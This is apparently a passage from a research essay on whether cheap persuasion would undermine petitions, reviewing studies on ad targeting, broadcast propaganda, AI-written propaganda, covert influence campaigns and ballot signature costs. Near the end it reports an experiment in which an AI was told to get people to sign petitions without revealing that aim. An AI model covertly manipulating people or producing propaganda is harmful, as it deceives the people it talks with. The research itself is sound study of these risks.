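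Suppose a campaign would pay $50 for a new supporter, and its advertisement wins over one viewer in 1,000. Each view is then worth 5 cents to the campaign. If the next-highest bid is 4 cents, the campaign gets the view for 4 cents and pays $40 per supporter. A message twice as persuasive would cut this to $20 if no other bidder's message improved. But if the runner-up's message also became twice as persuasive, the runner-up would bid 8 cents, the campaign would again pay $40 per supporter, and the platform would keep the entire saving.

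In real auctions, platforms also consider how likely a user is to respond, so an engaging advertisement can win with a lower bid. Most of a campaign's rivals are selling products, and a better argument for a ballot measure doesn't help a shoe company sell shoes. Prices would therefore absorb only part of an improvement confined to politics. In the cheap-persuasion scenario, though, the shoe company would also have near-best persuasion, so prices could absorb more of the improvement.

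Higher prices for attention would not restore the screening that cheap persuasion removed. In the earlier example, better persuasion raised the response rate to 60 percent for the popular cause and 40 percent for the fringe one. If bidding then raised the price of a contact to $40, the fringe cause would again pay $100 per supporter, but the popular cause would pay $67, up from its original $10. Petitions would be expensive for everyone, and only the causes with the most money would qualify.

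### Matching advertisements to personality

The beauty advertisements reached 3.1 million people, of whom 390 bought something. About 15 in 100,000 people bought after seeing an advertisement that matched their personality, compared with 10 in 100,000 for a mismatched one. Matching cut the advertising cost per sale from about £12.70 to £8.10. In two further experiments by Matz and colleagues, matching raised installations of a crossword app by about 31 percent and of a puzzle game by about 15 percent.

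Eckles, Gordon and Johnson objected that Facebook had not delivered these advertisements at random. An advertiser picks an audience, but the platform's software selects which members of it see each advertisement, favouring those it predicts will respond. *The A-B Test Deception* describes the same problem in the testing tools that platforms offer advertisers. Each advertisement goes to a different mix of users, so a difference in response may come from the users rather than the advertisements. *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions* (2026) reports signs that Meta did not distribute that study's advertisements at random either.

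A small difference in the groups' shares of regular customers could produce the whole result. Suppose 1 in 200 of the retailer's regular customers buys something whichever advertisement they see, and 1 in 20,000 other people does. A group with 1 percent regular customers would make about 10 purchases per 100,000 people, and a group with 2 percent would make about 15.

The click rates add to the doubt, because matched and mismatched advertisements both drew clicks from 0.33 percent of the people they reached. The difference in sales arose after the click, when 4.6 percent of those who clicked on a matched advertisement bought something, compared with 3.0 percent for mismatched ones. The matched advertisements may have attracted more interested shoppers, or Facebook may have shown them to people who were more likely to buy, and the sales figures are consistent with both explanations. Even if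 matching caused the whole difference, it added only 5 buyers for every 100,000 people reached.

### One good message or many

Sending different messages to different people helps only if those people respond differently. Suppose advertisement A moves young voters by three points and old voters by one, while advertisement B does the reverse. If the two groups are the same size, either advertisement alone moves the public by two points, and showing each group the one that works better on it moves the public by three. If both advertisements move everyone by two points, targeting adds nothing.

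Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, found little of the variation in advertisements' effects that targeting relies on. During the 2016 presidential campaign, they ran 59 survey experiments that tested 49 real advertisements on 34,000 people. On average, an advertisement moved opinion of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was too little to distinguish from zero. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded by similar amounts, and attack advertisements worked about as well as positive ones.

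But almost everyone already had an opinion of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. Tappin and colleagues (2023) tested advertisements about two less familiar topics, universal basic income and an immigration bill called the U.S. Citizenship Act of 2021. According to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, they first showed many video advertisements to some 23,000 people and trained a model to predict which would work best on whom. They then showed about 5,000 new people an advertisement chosen at random, the one that had done best overall, or the one the model picked for them.

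Targeting on a single attribute, such as party, was as much as 70 percent more effective than showing everyone the best advertisement. Adding more attributes brought no further gain. The advantage varied a lot between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment that imitated a less common kind of campaign. Targeting can help, but a single attribute may be most of what a campaign needs to know about a voter.

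Language models removed the need to prepare advertisements in advance. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, gave people's personal details to OpenAI's GPT-4, which wrote each person a message of about 200 words on the spot. Some messages were tailored to the person's real attributes, some were tailored to false attributes, and others were untargeted.

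| Issue | Tailored to true attributes | Tailored to false attributes | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 4.2 | 11.9 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Average of all four | 4.8 | 3.1 | 6.2 |

Hackenburg and Margetts measured persuasion as the gain in support, in percentage points, over people who got no message. Overall, GPT-4's untargeted messages did at least as well as its tailored ones, and messages based on nine attributes did no better than messages based on one. Messages based on false attributes were only half as persuasive as untargeted ones. Hackenburg and Margetts suggested that GPT-4 may have relied on stereotypes of each group. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they stressed that better models or methods might well benefit from personal data.

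Later results are mixed. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found in four studies that advertisements matched to personality were more persuasive than others. But Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, pointed out that the differences between advertisements were much larger than the gain from personalising them. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) found that messages from an AI moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points, with no clear benefit from personalisation. The large British experiments on conversation described earlier also found that personalisation helped little. AI has made personalised messages almost free to write, but the evidence that personalising them matters much is no stronger than it was in 2017.

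Finding a message that works on everyone may be more effective than targeting, and campaigns already look for one. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments in which 51 American campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. The features of successful advertisements changed from one election to the next, so a campaign can't simply copy what worked last time. An AI could write another 617 advertisements in minutes, but testing them would still require hundreds of thousands of participants.

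### Advertising in real elections

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined the results of 40 earlier field experiments and added nine of their own. Their best guess was that contact in the last two months of a general election persuades about 1 voter in 800. They thought the earlier experiments could support a rate no higher than 1 in 175.

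In the nine new experiments, canvassers spoke to voters face to face and still had no effect on average, so inattention does not explain why they failed. Kalla and Broockman argued that by that point in the campaign, most voters had heard what they wanted to know and could follow their party. Canvassers and advertisers often changed minds when they started many months earlier, but the effect was gone by election day.

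There were exceptions in some states, where the canvassing organisation ran experiments early in the campaign to find out which kinds of voters were persuadable, then concentrated on them. Kalla and Broockman reported in *What Campaigns Need to Know* (2017) that in one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than ordinary targeting. In this case, knowing whom to talk to helped far more than knowing what to say to each person, but the organisation had to pay for thousands of conversations to identify those voters.

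Some critics thought that field experiments found such small effects because they tested so little advertising. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023) addressed this criticism in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* by studying an entire campaign. Acronym, a left-leaning non-profit, spent $8.9 million over eight months on digital advertisements against Trump and for Joe Biden in five battleground states. It withheld the advertisements from a random control group, while the people it targeted saw an average of 754 each.

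Overall turnout did not change, but it rose by 0.4 percentage points among people a statistical model identified as leaning toward Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those leaning toward Trump. The campaign spent roughly $5 on each person in the treatment group, so an extra vote from a Biden leaner cost around $1,300. Some Trump leaners may also have switched sides, but public records show only who voted, not which candidate they chose.

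In an experiment by Allcott and colleagues, Meta removed all political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen users for six weeks before the 2020 election. The experiment included 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Facebook users in the control group saw an average of 23 political advertisements a week. Removing the advertisements had no detectable effect on turnout, opinions of the candidates, polarisation, political knowledge or donations.

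The campaigns' goals explain part of this result. About 46 percent of the presidential advertisements asked for money, and only 26 percent aimed to persuade. Most of the advertisements went to the party's own supporters, and undecided voters saw fewer than decided voters did. These were experienced campaigns with detailed data and a strong incentive to win votes, so they may have learned that trying to persuade people who didn't already support them was a poor use of money.

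### Small effects and noisy data

The failure to find an effect does not show that the money was wasted. Allcott and colleagues estimated that $1,000 of Facebook advertising produced between a loss of 1 net vote and a gain of 30. They cite an estimate of about 6 votes per $1,000 for television. Their data are therefore consistent with Facebook advertising being anywhere from useless to five times as cost-effective as television.

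Businesses face the same uncertainty, even though they have much better data. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, examined 25 field experiments in which large American retailers and brokerages spent a total of $2.8 million on advertising. The typical confidence interval for the return on that spending was more than 100 percentage points wide. An advertiser whose true return was 20 percent might have been unable to rule out a 25 percent loss or a 70 percent gain.

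The trouble is that individual purchases vary enormously compared with the cost of an advertisement. A common rule of thumb for the size of an experiment is:

**people needed in each group ≈ 16 × (σ / δ)²**

Here σ is the standard deviation of the outcome and δ is the effect the researchers want to detect. Lewis and Rao found that the standard deviation of sales was commonly ten times the average. Suppose customers spend $10 on average, with a standard deviation of $100, and the retailer keeps half of each sale as profit. A campaign that costs 20 cents per person breaks even if it adds 40 cents to average sales. Detecting that increase takes about a million people in each group. Distinguishing a 10 percent return from breaking even means detecting a difference of 4 cents in average sales, which takes 100 million people in each group.

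Effects on votes are also hard to measure. In a close race, the standard deviation of a yes-or-no vote is about 0.5. To detect an effect on 1 voter in 800, researchers would need about 2.6 million people in each group, and would have to find out how each person voted.

Asking people what persuades them is cheaper but unreliable. Chen and colleagues note that ratings of a message's persuasiveness rarely match its real effect. The people who got accurately tailored messages from GPT-4 were slightly more likely to think the messages would persuade someone like themselves, but the messages were no better at persuading them.

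Even if an AI can write a better message, a campaign still has to tell which message is better, and the differences that matter may be too small to detect.

### Asking for less than a vote

Petition campaigns and fundraisers have an easier task than candidates in some respects. Kalla and Broockman found that contact persuaded about 3.2 voters in 100 in ballot-measure campaigns, roughly 25 times their best guess for general elections. Ballot measures have no party label, and people may know little about them. A petition for an obscure proposal is more like a ballot measure than a presidential race.

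Companies also get quicker feedback than political campaigns. David Rand, one of Tappin's co-authors, told MIT News that a company selling widgets learns who bought one and can keep improving its targeting, while campaigns rarely get reliable information about votes. Signatures and donations can be tracked more like sales. If an AI tried hundreds of opening lines on visitors to an online donation page, the results would soon show which ones brought in money.

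Small requests may need little persuasion. In four field experiments with 542,804 people, *Interventions to Bolster Benefits Take-Up* tested messages telling low-income Californians about tax credits and stimulus payments they could claim. Simple emails, texts and recorded calls raised the share of people who claimed by 0.14 to 2 percentage points, an increase of 150 to more than 500 percent over people who received no message. This was mobilisation, since most people already want money they are owed. Different wording, more precise targeting and more intensive help added only "minimal additional benefits", according to California Policy Lab's *Email and robocall nudges helped thousands of low-income Californians*.

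Targeting of this kind could weaken a petition's screening without changing anyone's mind. In a state with 3 million voters, a cause with 4 percent support has 120,000 potential signers, slightly more than Oregon required for Initiative Petition 28. A gatherer who approaches voters at random must stop about 25 to find one supporter. If good data made half of the people approached supporters, the cost per signature would fall by more than 90 percent at the same price per contact. A cause with 40 percent support could save at most 60 percent, so targeting helps fringe causes most. The signatures would still come from people who already supported the cause, so targeting threatens an honest count less than persuasion would.

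Disclosure rules may do little to weaken targeting. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) tested pop-up warnings on political advertisements matched to people's personalities, and the matched advertisements remained more persuasive than unmatched ones despite the warnings.

The advertising studies are a poorer guide to how well conversation persuades. A video can't answer objections, and chatbots have changed paid participants' views much more than most advertisements do. But the canvassers in Kalla and Broockman's experiments could also answer objections, and they changed hardly any votes near election day. Unlike someone hearing about a petition for the first time, most of those voters had a party to guide them and had followed the race for months.

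## What propaganda research shows

Broadcasting made persuasion cheap long before AI did. Once a radio station is on the air, reaching one more listener costs nothing, and governments and parties have used radio and television to move large numbers of people to vote and even to kill. The largest effects came where the broadcaster controlled the channel and opponents could hardly reply, while cheaper messages alone have achieved much less.

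### Using gaps in reception

Comparing a propaganda station's audience with other people reveals little about the station's effect, because people choose stations they already agree with. Researchers therefore look for places where reception differs by accident. For example, a hill may block the signal to one of two otherwise similar villages. If the hill has no other connection with politics, any difference in how the villages vote is an effect of the broadcasts.

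Suppose a party has 40 percent support in villages without reception and 43 percent in villages with it, where 30 percent of residents listen. The persuasion rate is 0.03 / (0.3 × 0.6), or about 17 percent. A three-point gap between places can therefore reflect a large effect on the people who listened.

Comparing villages that receive a radio station with villages where hills block the signal has two main weaknesses. Hills can affect roads, farming and wealth as well as reception. And villagers talk to their neighbours, so a broadcast can influence people who never heard it, and a village without reception may not show what would have happened without the station.

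### Radio in the Rwandan genocide

Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, tried to address both problems. Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) went on the air in July 1993 and soon became Rwanda's most popular station. During the 1994 genocide, which killed between 500,000 and a million people, it broadcast calls to exterminate the Tutsi minority. Yanagizawa-Drott used its transmitter locations and the terrain to calculate how much of each village could receive the station. He then compared this with the number of people from each village later prosecuted for violence.

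A one-standard-deviation increase in a village's coverage by the station that incited genocide raised participation in the violence by 12 to 13 percent. Coverage by another station, which did not incite genocide, had no effect, so the result is less likely to have come from some other feature of villages with good reception.

Participation in militias also rose in villages whose neighbours could hear RTLM. Yanagizawa-Drott estimated how many fewer people would have taken part if the station had not existed:

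| Type of violence | People prosecuted | Number attributed to RTLM | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Militias and other organised groups | 77,000 | 22,000 | 29% |
| Individuals outside those groups | 432,000 | 29,000 | 7% |
| Total | 509,000 | 51,000 | 10% |

Of the 22,000 militia members, about 6,000 joined because their own village could receive the station, and the other 16,000 joined because nearby villages could. Interviews with perpetrators suggest that the station persuaded a limited number of local leaders, who then went to neighbouring villages and recruited others face to face.

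The total of 51,000 is uncertain. People who can receive a station don't necessarily listen to it, and a later re-examination argued that what is known of Rwandans' listening habits undermines the estimate. It also found that including radio reception did not improve the model's predictions of violence in data held back from the analysis. A real effect can fail that test if other causes matter much more, so the criticism casts more doubt on the size of the effect than on its existence.

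### Germany and Ukraine

*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) used differences in radio reception to study how broadcasts affected support for the Nazis. From 1929 the Weimar government broadcast political news favourable to itself, and support for the Nazis grew more slowly where people could receive it. The Nazis controlled the radio after Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, and by the March election it was winning them votes.

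Later broadcasts also led ordinary Germans to commit antisemitic acts and denounce Jews to the authorities. This effect was strongest in places with a long history of antisemitism, and the broadcasts backfired where antisemitism had historically been weak.

Peisakhin and Rozenas (2018), in *Electoral Effects of Biased Media*, found a similar split in Ukraine. Russian analogue television reached some Ukrainian settlements near the border but not their neighbours. They compared how these settlements voted in the 2014 presidential and parliamentary elections, shortly after Russia annexed Crimea, and surveyed residents about their viewing and opinions. Russian television persuaded people who had previously supported pro-Russian candidates. It either had no effect on people who disliked Russia or turned them further against it.

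The overall result therefore depended on who lived in the area. If a channel wins its preferred candidates the votes of 10 percent of sympathisers but loses them the votes of 5 percent of everyone else, they gain 5.5 points where 70 percent of people are sympathisers and lose half a point where only 30 percent are. The border region had long favoured pro-Russian candidates, and Peisakhin and Rozenas estimated that Russian television substantially increased their vote there. The survey indicated that it did this by changing attitudes, not just by getting existing supporters to the polls.

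### What large effects seem to require

Germany provides the best evidence that it matters who controls a medium, because radio helped opposite sides there within a few years. In Rwanda, radio was the only source of news for most people. Newspapers had few rural readers, and the government's station, Radio Rwanda, was distrusted and largely inactive in the first weeks of the genocide. Nobody who wanted to contradict RTLM could reach a comparable audience.

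But propaganda can work without a monopoly. Ukrainians near the border could also watch Ukrainian channels, and Russian television still won votes. Rebuttals may also achieve less than intended. UC Merced's *In China, Misinformation Skews Views of Government* reports political scientist Haifeng Huang's finding that anti-government rumours reduced Chinese people's trust in their government, and that rebuttals usually did little to restore it.

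Whether the audience is already inclined to agree seems to matter more consistently, since propaganda failed or backfired among unsympathetic people in both Germany and Ukraine. This might matter less in conversation, because nearly half of the opponents in the British experiments described earlier changed sides after talking to an AI. However, those experiments dealt with ordinary policy questions, and the participants were not in the middle of a war.

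Listeners to a broadcast also know that other people have heard it. RTLM made it clear that the government would not punish people for killing Tutsis or taking their property. Someone deciding whether to join an attack could assume that the neighbours had heard the same thing, which matters when people are more willing to act if they expect others to. This could explain why militia violence spread between villages, but ordinary recruitment by militia leaders could explain it equally well, and none of the three studies separates the two explanations.

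If persuasion were easy to produce, every cause could have an excellent argument, but none would control the country's only radio station. Someone talking privately with a chatbot would also have to take its word that the neighbours had heard the same thing. The radio studies are therefore a poor guide to petitions, which people sign individually without needing to know what their neighbours will do.

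### Propaganda that nobody believes

Some propaganda works even though its audience finds it ridiculous. In *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015), Huang studied Chinese college students who took compulsory courses in political education. According to UC Merced's summary, the courses generally did not persuade the students, but did shape their beliefs about the government's capacity to control society. A state that can make millions of people attend dull lectures can probably also deal with a protest. In a later experiment, Huang (2018) found that crude propaganda worsened people's opinion of the regime but made them less willing to protest against it.

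Like a long petition, this kind of propaganda is informative because it is harder for some to produce than for others. Suppose a nationwide propaganda campaign is worth $5 million to any government, and costs a strong government $1 million and a weak one $10 million. Only the strong government will pay for it, so citizens can infer the government's strength from the campaign, even if they find the content silly. If both costs fell by 90 percent, the weak government would run the campaign too, and citizens could no longer infer strength from it.

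Cheap persuasion probably wouldn't cause such a fall. Most of the expense is in controlling schools, broadcasters and officials, and software that can write a flawless lecture can't make people attend it. A government that relies on intimidation would also gain little from better arguments, because intimidation doesn't require the audience to agree.

Distraction is another way to use propaganda without convincing anyone. Chinese officials write social media posts while posing as ordinary citizens. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, studied 43,757 of these posts, found in leaked emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people. Government offices wrote nearly all of them. About 80 percent were cheerleading, such as tributes to revolutionary martyrs. Journalists and scholars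 had long assumed that such posts argued with the government's critics, but in a random sample of 200, none argued with anybody or taunted a foreign country.

The posts came in bursts, often when officials had reason to fear a protest. After riots in Shanshan, in the western region of Xinjiang, the district sent an email at 5:30 p.m. that pointed to popular posts about the violence. By 8 p.m. it had reported creating hundreds of posts on subjects such as local economic development and President Xi Jinping's "China Dream".

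King and colleagues estimated that officials across China write about 448 million of these posts a year. They assumed that the rest of the country produces them at about the same rate per internet user as Zhanggong, so the estimate could be far from the true number. If it is right, the posts make up only about 1 in 180 of those on Chinese social media, which may be why their timing matters. They inferred the aim of distraction from the posts' content and timing, and could not measure whether it worked.

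Posts that present officials' words as the opinions of ordinary citizens are false participation. If they succeed, they make it harder for anyone organising a protest to get attention, without changing what anyone thinks about the government. They work by distracting people, so better arguments would not make them more effective.

If persuasion took little effort, the government might instead start arguing with its critics. King and colleagues suggest that it avoids this partly because arguing with critics rarely silences them. That reason would weaken if an AI could win over many of the critics it talked to. But King and colleagues also think the government uses people's complaints to learn which local officials are doing badly, and it would lose that information if it talked people out of complaining.

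### Propaganda online

Covert campaigns on social media can send messages cheaply, as a radio station does, but they don't control the channel. Russia's Internet Research Agency ran the best-known one, in which its staff posed as Americans online before the 2016 presidential election. For *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during the election campaign and collected the posts that appeared in their feeds.

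Posts from the Russian accounts may have reached an estimated 32 million Americans. But 1 percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure, and strong Republicans, who needed the least persuading to vote for Donald Trump, saw about nine times as many of the posts as Democrats or independents did. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about 4 posts a day from Russian accounts, 35 from American politicians and 106 from national news media.

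Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in opinions or votes. Their central estimate was a shift of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90 percent interval from 1.15 points against him to 0.78 points in his favour. These figures apply to Twitter users, who were about 21 percent of American adults. If nobody else was affected, a 0.78-point switch to Trump among them would have changed the national margin by about a third of a point. By comparison, Trump won Wisconsin by 0.77 points.

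The study did not assign exposure at random, so it can't establish cause. It also covers only one platform and leaves out other kinds of interference, such as hacking. It is still good evidence that many posts can have very little influence when they compete with far more posts from everyone else.

People who actually read propaganda respond quite differently. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) describes a December 2021 experiment with 8,221 Americans. The researchers took six short articles from covert campaigns probably linked to Russia or Iran, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, write others on the same subjects. They then asked participants whether they agreed with each article's main claim, such as that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border.

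| What people read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| No article on the subject | 24.4% |
| Real propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles, from better-written instructions | 46.4% |
| The best of those on each subject | 52.7% |

Among people who would not otherwise have agreed, the real propaganda persuaded about 30 percent and GPT-3's articles about 25 percent. The figure of 52.7 percent somewhat overstates the AI's persuasiveness, because Goldstein and colleagues used the same survey to choose the best articles. A propagandist would have to pick them in advance or pay for a test. Even so, by 2021 a person with little skill could use AI to produce propaganda about as persuasive as real propaganda.

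*Generative propaganda*, by Wack and colleagues (2025), compared articles from DC Weekly, a propaganda site with ties to Russia, before and after it began using AI. AI helped the site publish more articles on a wider range of topics. The researchers also showed survey participants articles about the invasion of Ukraine from both periods, and the AI-assisted ones were about as persuasive as the earlier ones. The experiment did not test whether the site could attract readers, because participants were given the articles to read.

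OpenAI has published reports since 2024 on covert campaigns that use ChatGPT, and most of the campaigns seem to fail to find an audience. The first report rated five campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, a researcher of influence operations, devised in 2020. A campaign in category 1 stays within one community on one platform. In category 4 it reaches the mainstream media, in category 5 celebrities or politicians repeat it, and in category 6 it provokes a policy response or some other concrete action. Tadepalli notes that none of the five scored above 2. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

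The evidence for Tadepalli's claim that these campaigns are "hilariously ineffective" is incomplete, because OpenAI can report only the campaigns it catches, and a campaign that fools its audience may also be better at avoiding detection. The scale measures how far a message spreads, not how many people believe it.

A covert campaign might reach more people through someone who already has an audience, for example by getting its articles into an existing publication. Persuasive messages that take little effort to produce could help the campaign win over an editor, but it would still need staff and planning to keep up the deception.

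### Are people hard to fool?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argued in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than commonly thought. They compare a claim with what they already believe, consider the arguments for it, and ask whether the speaker is competent and honest. They usually reject a claim that fails these tests. On this view, propaganda succeeds mainly by telling people what they were already inclined to accept.

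The German and Ukrainian results fit this well, especially the finding that propaganda backfired among people who disliked the message. But people can be inclined to agree without yet being convinced. Peisakhin and Rozenas found that Russian television changed its viewers' attitudes, so it did more than repeat what they already thought.

Rwanda is harder to classify. RTLM told listeners that killers would go unpunished, which was true at the time, so people who acted on that assurance were not fooled by it. The station also spread false stories of Tutsi conspiracies, and Yanagizawa-Drott found suggestive evidence that it had more effect in villages where fewer people were educated or could read. This is compatible with Mercier's account, because people with no other source of news have little to check a claim against. But it means their resistance depends on having other sources, which a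 propagandist who controls the channel can take away.

The experiments with AI challenge Mercier's view more directly. Goldstein and colleagues changed many people's answers with articles of about 150 to 300 words, some of which made false claims. In the British conversations, people were hardly more likely to suspect an AI of making things up when more of its claims were false. Mercier could reply that these people had little reason to be careful, since a survey respondent loses nothing by being wrong about Syria. He argues that people hold many false beliefs loosely and rarely act on them.

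This reply is stronger for some institutions than for others. A donor who believes a false appeal loses money, and a militia recruit may lose much more, so both have a reason to check. Someone who signs a misleading petition loses only a few seconds and so has less reason to check, much like someone answering a survey.

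## Signature thresholds and other counts of public support

A signature requirement keeps the ballot short enough for voters to consider each question on it. In 26 American states, citizens can put laws to a statewide vote, and almost anyone can draft a proposal. The states therefore require signatures as evidence that a good number of people are interested in a proposal. They set the number far below a majority, because the vote will show whether a majority agrees.

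Some people sign a petition because they want the law, others because they think voters should decide, and others to get away from the person collecting signatures. The count includes all of them, so it is easily mistaken for a measure of support for the law. In June 2026, *California billionaire tax proposal is slated to qualify for the November ballot* (Austin, 2026) reported that a one-time 5 percent tax on billionaires had "sufficient public support" to qualify. Officials had established only that enough registered voters had signed.

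### From filing to the ballot

The Hoover Institution's *Why does California have ballot initiatives, and how do they work?* describes California's process, which is typical. Anyone can file a proposed law with the attorney general for $2,000, which the state refunds if the measure qualifies. The attorney general writes the title and summary that appear on the petition. Supporters then have 180 days to collect 546,651 valid signatures for a statute, or 874,641 for a constitutional amendment. These figures are 5 and 8 percent of the votes cast in the last election for governor.

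County officials check the signatures, usually by random sample. If the sample indicates that a petition has more than 110 percent of the signatures it needs, the measure qualifies without a full count. The billionaire tax had an estimated 980,438 valid signatures, or 112 percent of the number required, according to Political Wire's *Proposed California Billionaire Tax Clears Key Hurdle* (2026). The secretary of state certifies qualifying measures at least 131 days before the election, and voters accept or reject the text as its sponsors wrote it.

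Delays can stop a measure before anyone collects a signature. OPB reported that the organisers of two initiatives to open Oregon's primaries to all voters had postponed them until 2028, and that one leader blamed long court battles over the wording of the ballot title. But cheap persuasion would mainly affect the 180 days of collecting signatures, when a campaign needs hundreds of thousands of strangers to sign.

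### Paying people to ask

For most of the ballot initiative's history, campaigns could pay people to circulate petitions. Colorado made such payments a felony in 1980. A group that wanted to deregulate the state's trucking industry had six months to collect signatures from 5 percent of qualified voters, concluded that it needed paid help, and sued. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously struck down the ban in *Meyer v. Grant* (1988).

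The Supreme Court held that circulating a petition is "core political speech", because a circulator has to explain the proposal and argue for it. Colorado's ban on paying circulators reduced the number of people who could make the argument and the number who would hear it. Colorado had defended the ban as a way to make sure initiatives had enough grass-roots support, but the Court replied that the signature requirement already did this.

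According to that reply, the number of signatures is evidence of support however a campaign gets them. That view was reasonable if paid circulators mostly found people who already agreed, but it is weaker if a campaign with enough money can get signatures for almost anything. Buying signatures has since become the main expense of getting on the ballot.

Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, divides what each successful campaign spent on collecting signatures by the number it needed. Ballotpedia's *Ballot measure cost-per-required-signature (CPRS) analyses* gives these averages for recent election years:

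| Year | Initiatives | Average cost per required signature |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 40 | $3.22 |
| 2016 | 76 | $5.63 |
| 2018 | 68 | $6.52 |
| 2020 | 43 | $8.09 |
| 2022 | 30 | $12.70 |
| 2024 | 53 | $14.87 |

The 53 initiatives of 2024 cost $172.15 million to qualify, an average of $3.25 million each, according to Ballotpedia's *Ballot measure signature costs, 2024*. Consumer prices rose by about a third between 2014 and 2024, so inflation explains less than half of the increase in cost.

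Ballotpedia scheduled its analysis of 2026 for October of that year, after campaigns had filed their finance reports. Other reports suggest that prices stayed high. Winger (2026), in *New York Times Story on Paid Petitioners*, relays a figure of $15 per signature in California earlier in the year. At that rate, the signatures for a constitutional amendment would cost about $13 million. Griffiths (2026), in *California Is Spending More on Ballot Measures Than the Rest of America*, writes that signature costs reached a record that year and made it harder for grassroots groups to reach voters.

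### Does the threshold measure money?

Steve Fenberg, a former president of the Colorado Senate, thinks getting an initiative on the ballot is mostly a matter of money. "You basically just write a check," he said in Slevin (2026), *Colorado ballot questions, meant to keep special interests in check*, and he put the amount at $1 million to $3 million. Slevin also reports that Colorado voters have passed only 36 percent of the 256 citizen initiatives that have reached their ballot, compared with nearly 60 percent of the questions that legislators referred. So most of the initiatives that met the signature requirement did not have majority support, at least once voters had heard the opposition.

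The 2024 figures give little sign that campaigns for more popular proposals spent less per signature. The campaign for an abortion-rights initiative in Montana spent $48.21 per required signature, and the campaign for a minimum-wage initiative in Missouri spent 93 cents. Both initiatives won about 58 percent of the vote. In Colorado, where seven initiatives needed the same 124,238 signatures, the campaign to ban the hunting of mountain lions, bobcats and lynx spent $1.86 per signature and lost, while the campaign for an abortion-rights amendment spent $24.08 and won about 62 percent of the vote.

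These figures leave out the time volunteers give. Having hundreds of volunteers shows that some people care about a measure, but those people may be a devoted minority. In 2024, Idaho volunteers collected all the signatures for a ranked-choice voting initiative at no recorded cost, and about 70 percent of voters then rejected it. Prices also depend on factors unrelated to public opinion, such as how close the deadline is and how many other campaigns are hiring circulators that month.

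The fight over California's billionaire tax shows how easily both sides of a dispute can use money to meet the signature threshold. A health-care workers' union backed the tax, and by March 2026 a group of tech leaders had put $35 million into initiatives meant to block or weaken it (Governing's *Billionaires Fund Ballot Campaign to Block California Wealth Tax* (2026)). The tax and one measure that would counter it both qualified for the November ballot.

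If this objection is right, cheap persuasion would damage petitions less than the simple model in the first section implied, because signature requirements already give officials little information about public support. But the ballot would get longer, because the expense of petitioning now keeps most proposals off it. Voters who now face a dozen questions might face fifty, and would have less time to think about each.

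### An AI that asks for a signature

Most research on AI persuasion measures what people say they think. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) instead measured whether people signed real petitions. It reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults on the paid survey site Prolific, some of whom took part in both.

The researchers assigned each person to one of eight petitions. Most were from well-known organisations, such as Save the Children (on child poverty), the Woodland Trust (on protecting trees) and Compassion in World Farming (on the treatment of mother pigs). Participants then had a text conversation, averaging seven minutes, with an AI instructed to persuade them to sign without revealing that this was its aim. People in a control group instead talked to an AI about a neutral topic, such as recycling.

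Afterwards, people could sign by going to a separate page, entering a name and email address, agreeing to receive updates from the organisation and submitting the signature. The researchers counted only those who completed every step. The AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 19.7 points in the second, in March 2026. The second experiment used newer models, some different petitions and instructions designed to get people to act, so the difference doesn't show how fast AI is improving.

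The most surprising result was that the conversations that changed people's opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. Hackenburg and his co-authors compared 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment and eight sets of instructions in the second. The correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, neither distinguishable from zero.

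Instructing the AI to supply facts and evidence about the issue changed opinions most but increased signatures least, by 16.2 points. Getting people to plan when and how they would act added 21.2 points, and leading them from small commitments to larger ones added 20.6. An AI that could choose among all the techniques did best, adding 23.7 points. These are familiar sales methods, and the differences between them were small compared with the effect of having the conversation.

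Fifteen combinations are too few to establish that the two effects are unrelated. By a standard calculation, a correlation of 0.05 across 15 points is consistent with a true value anywhere from about -0.5 to 0.5, and eight points give an even wider range. The comparison is also between averages, so it can't show whether the people who changed their minds were the ones who signed.

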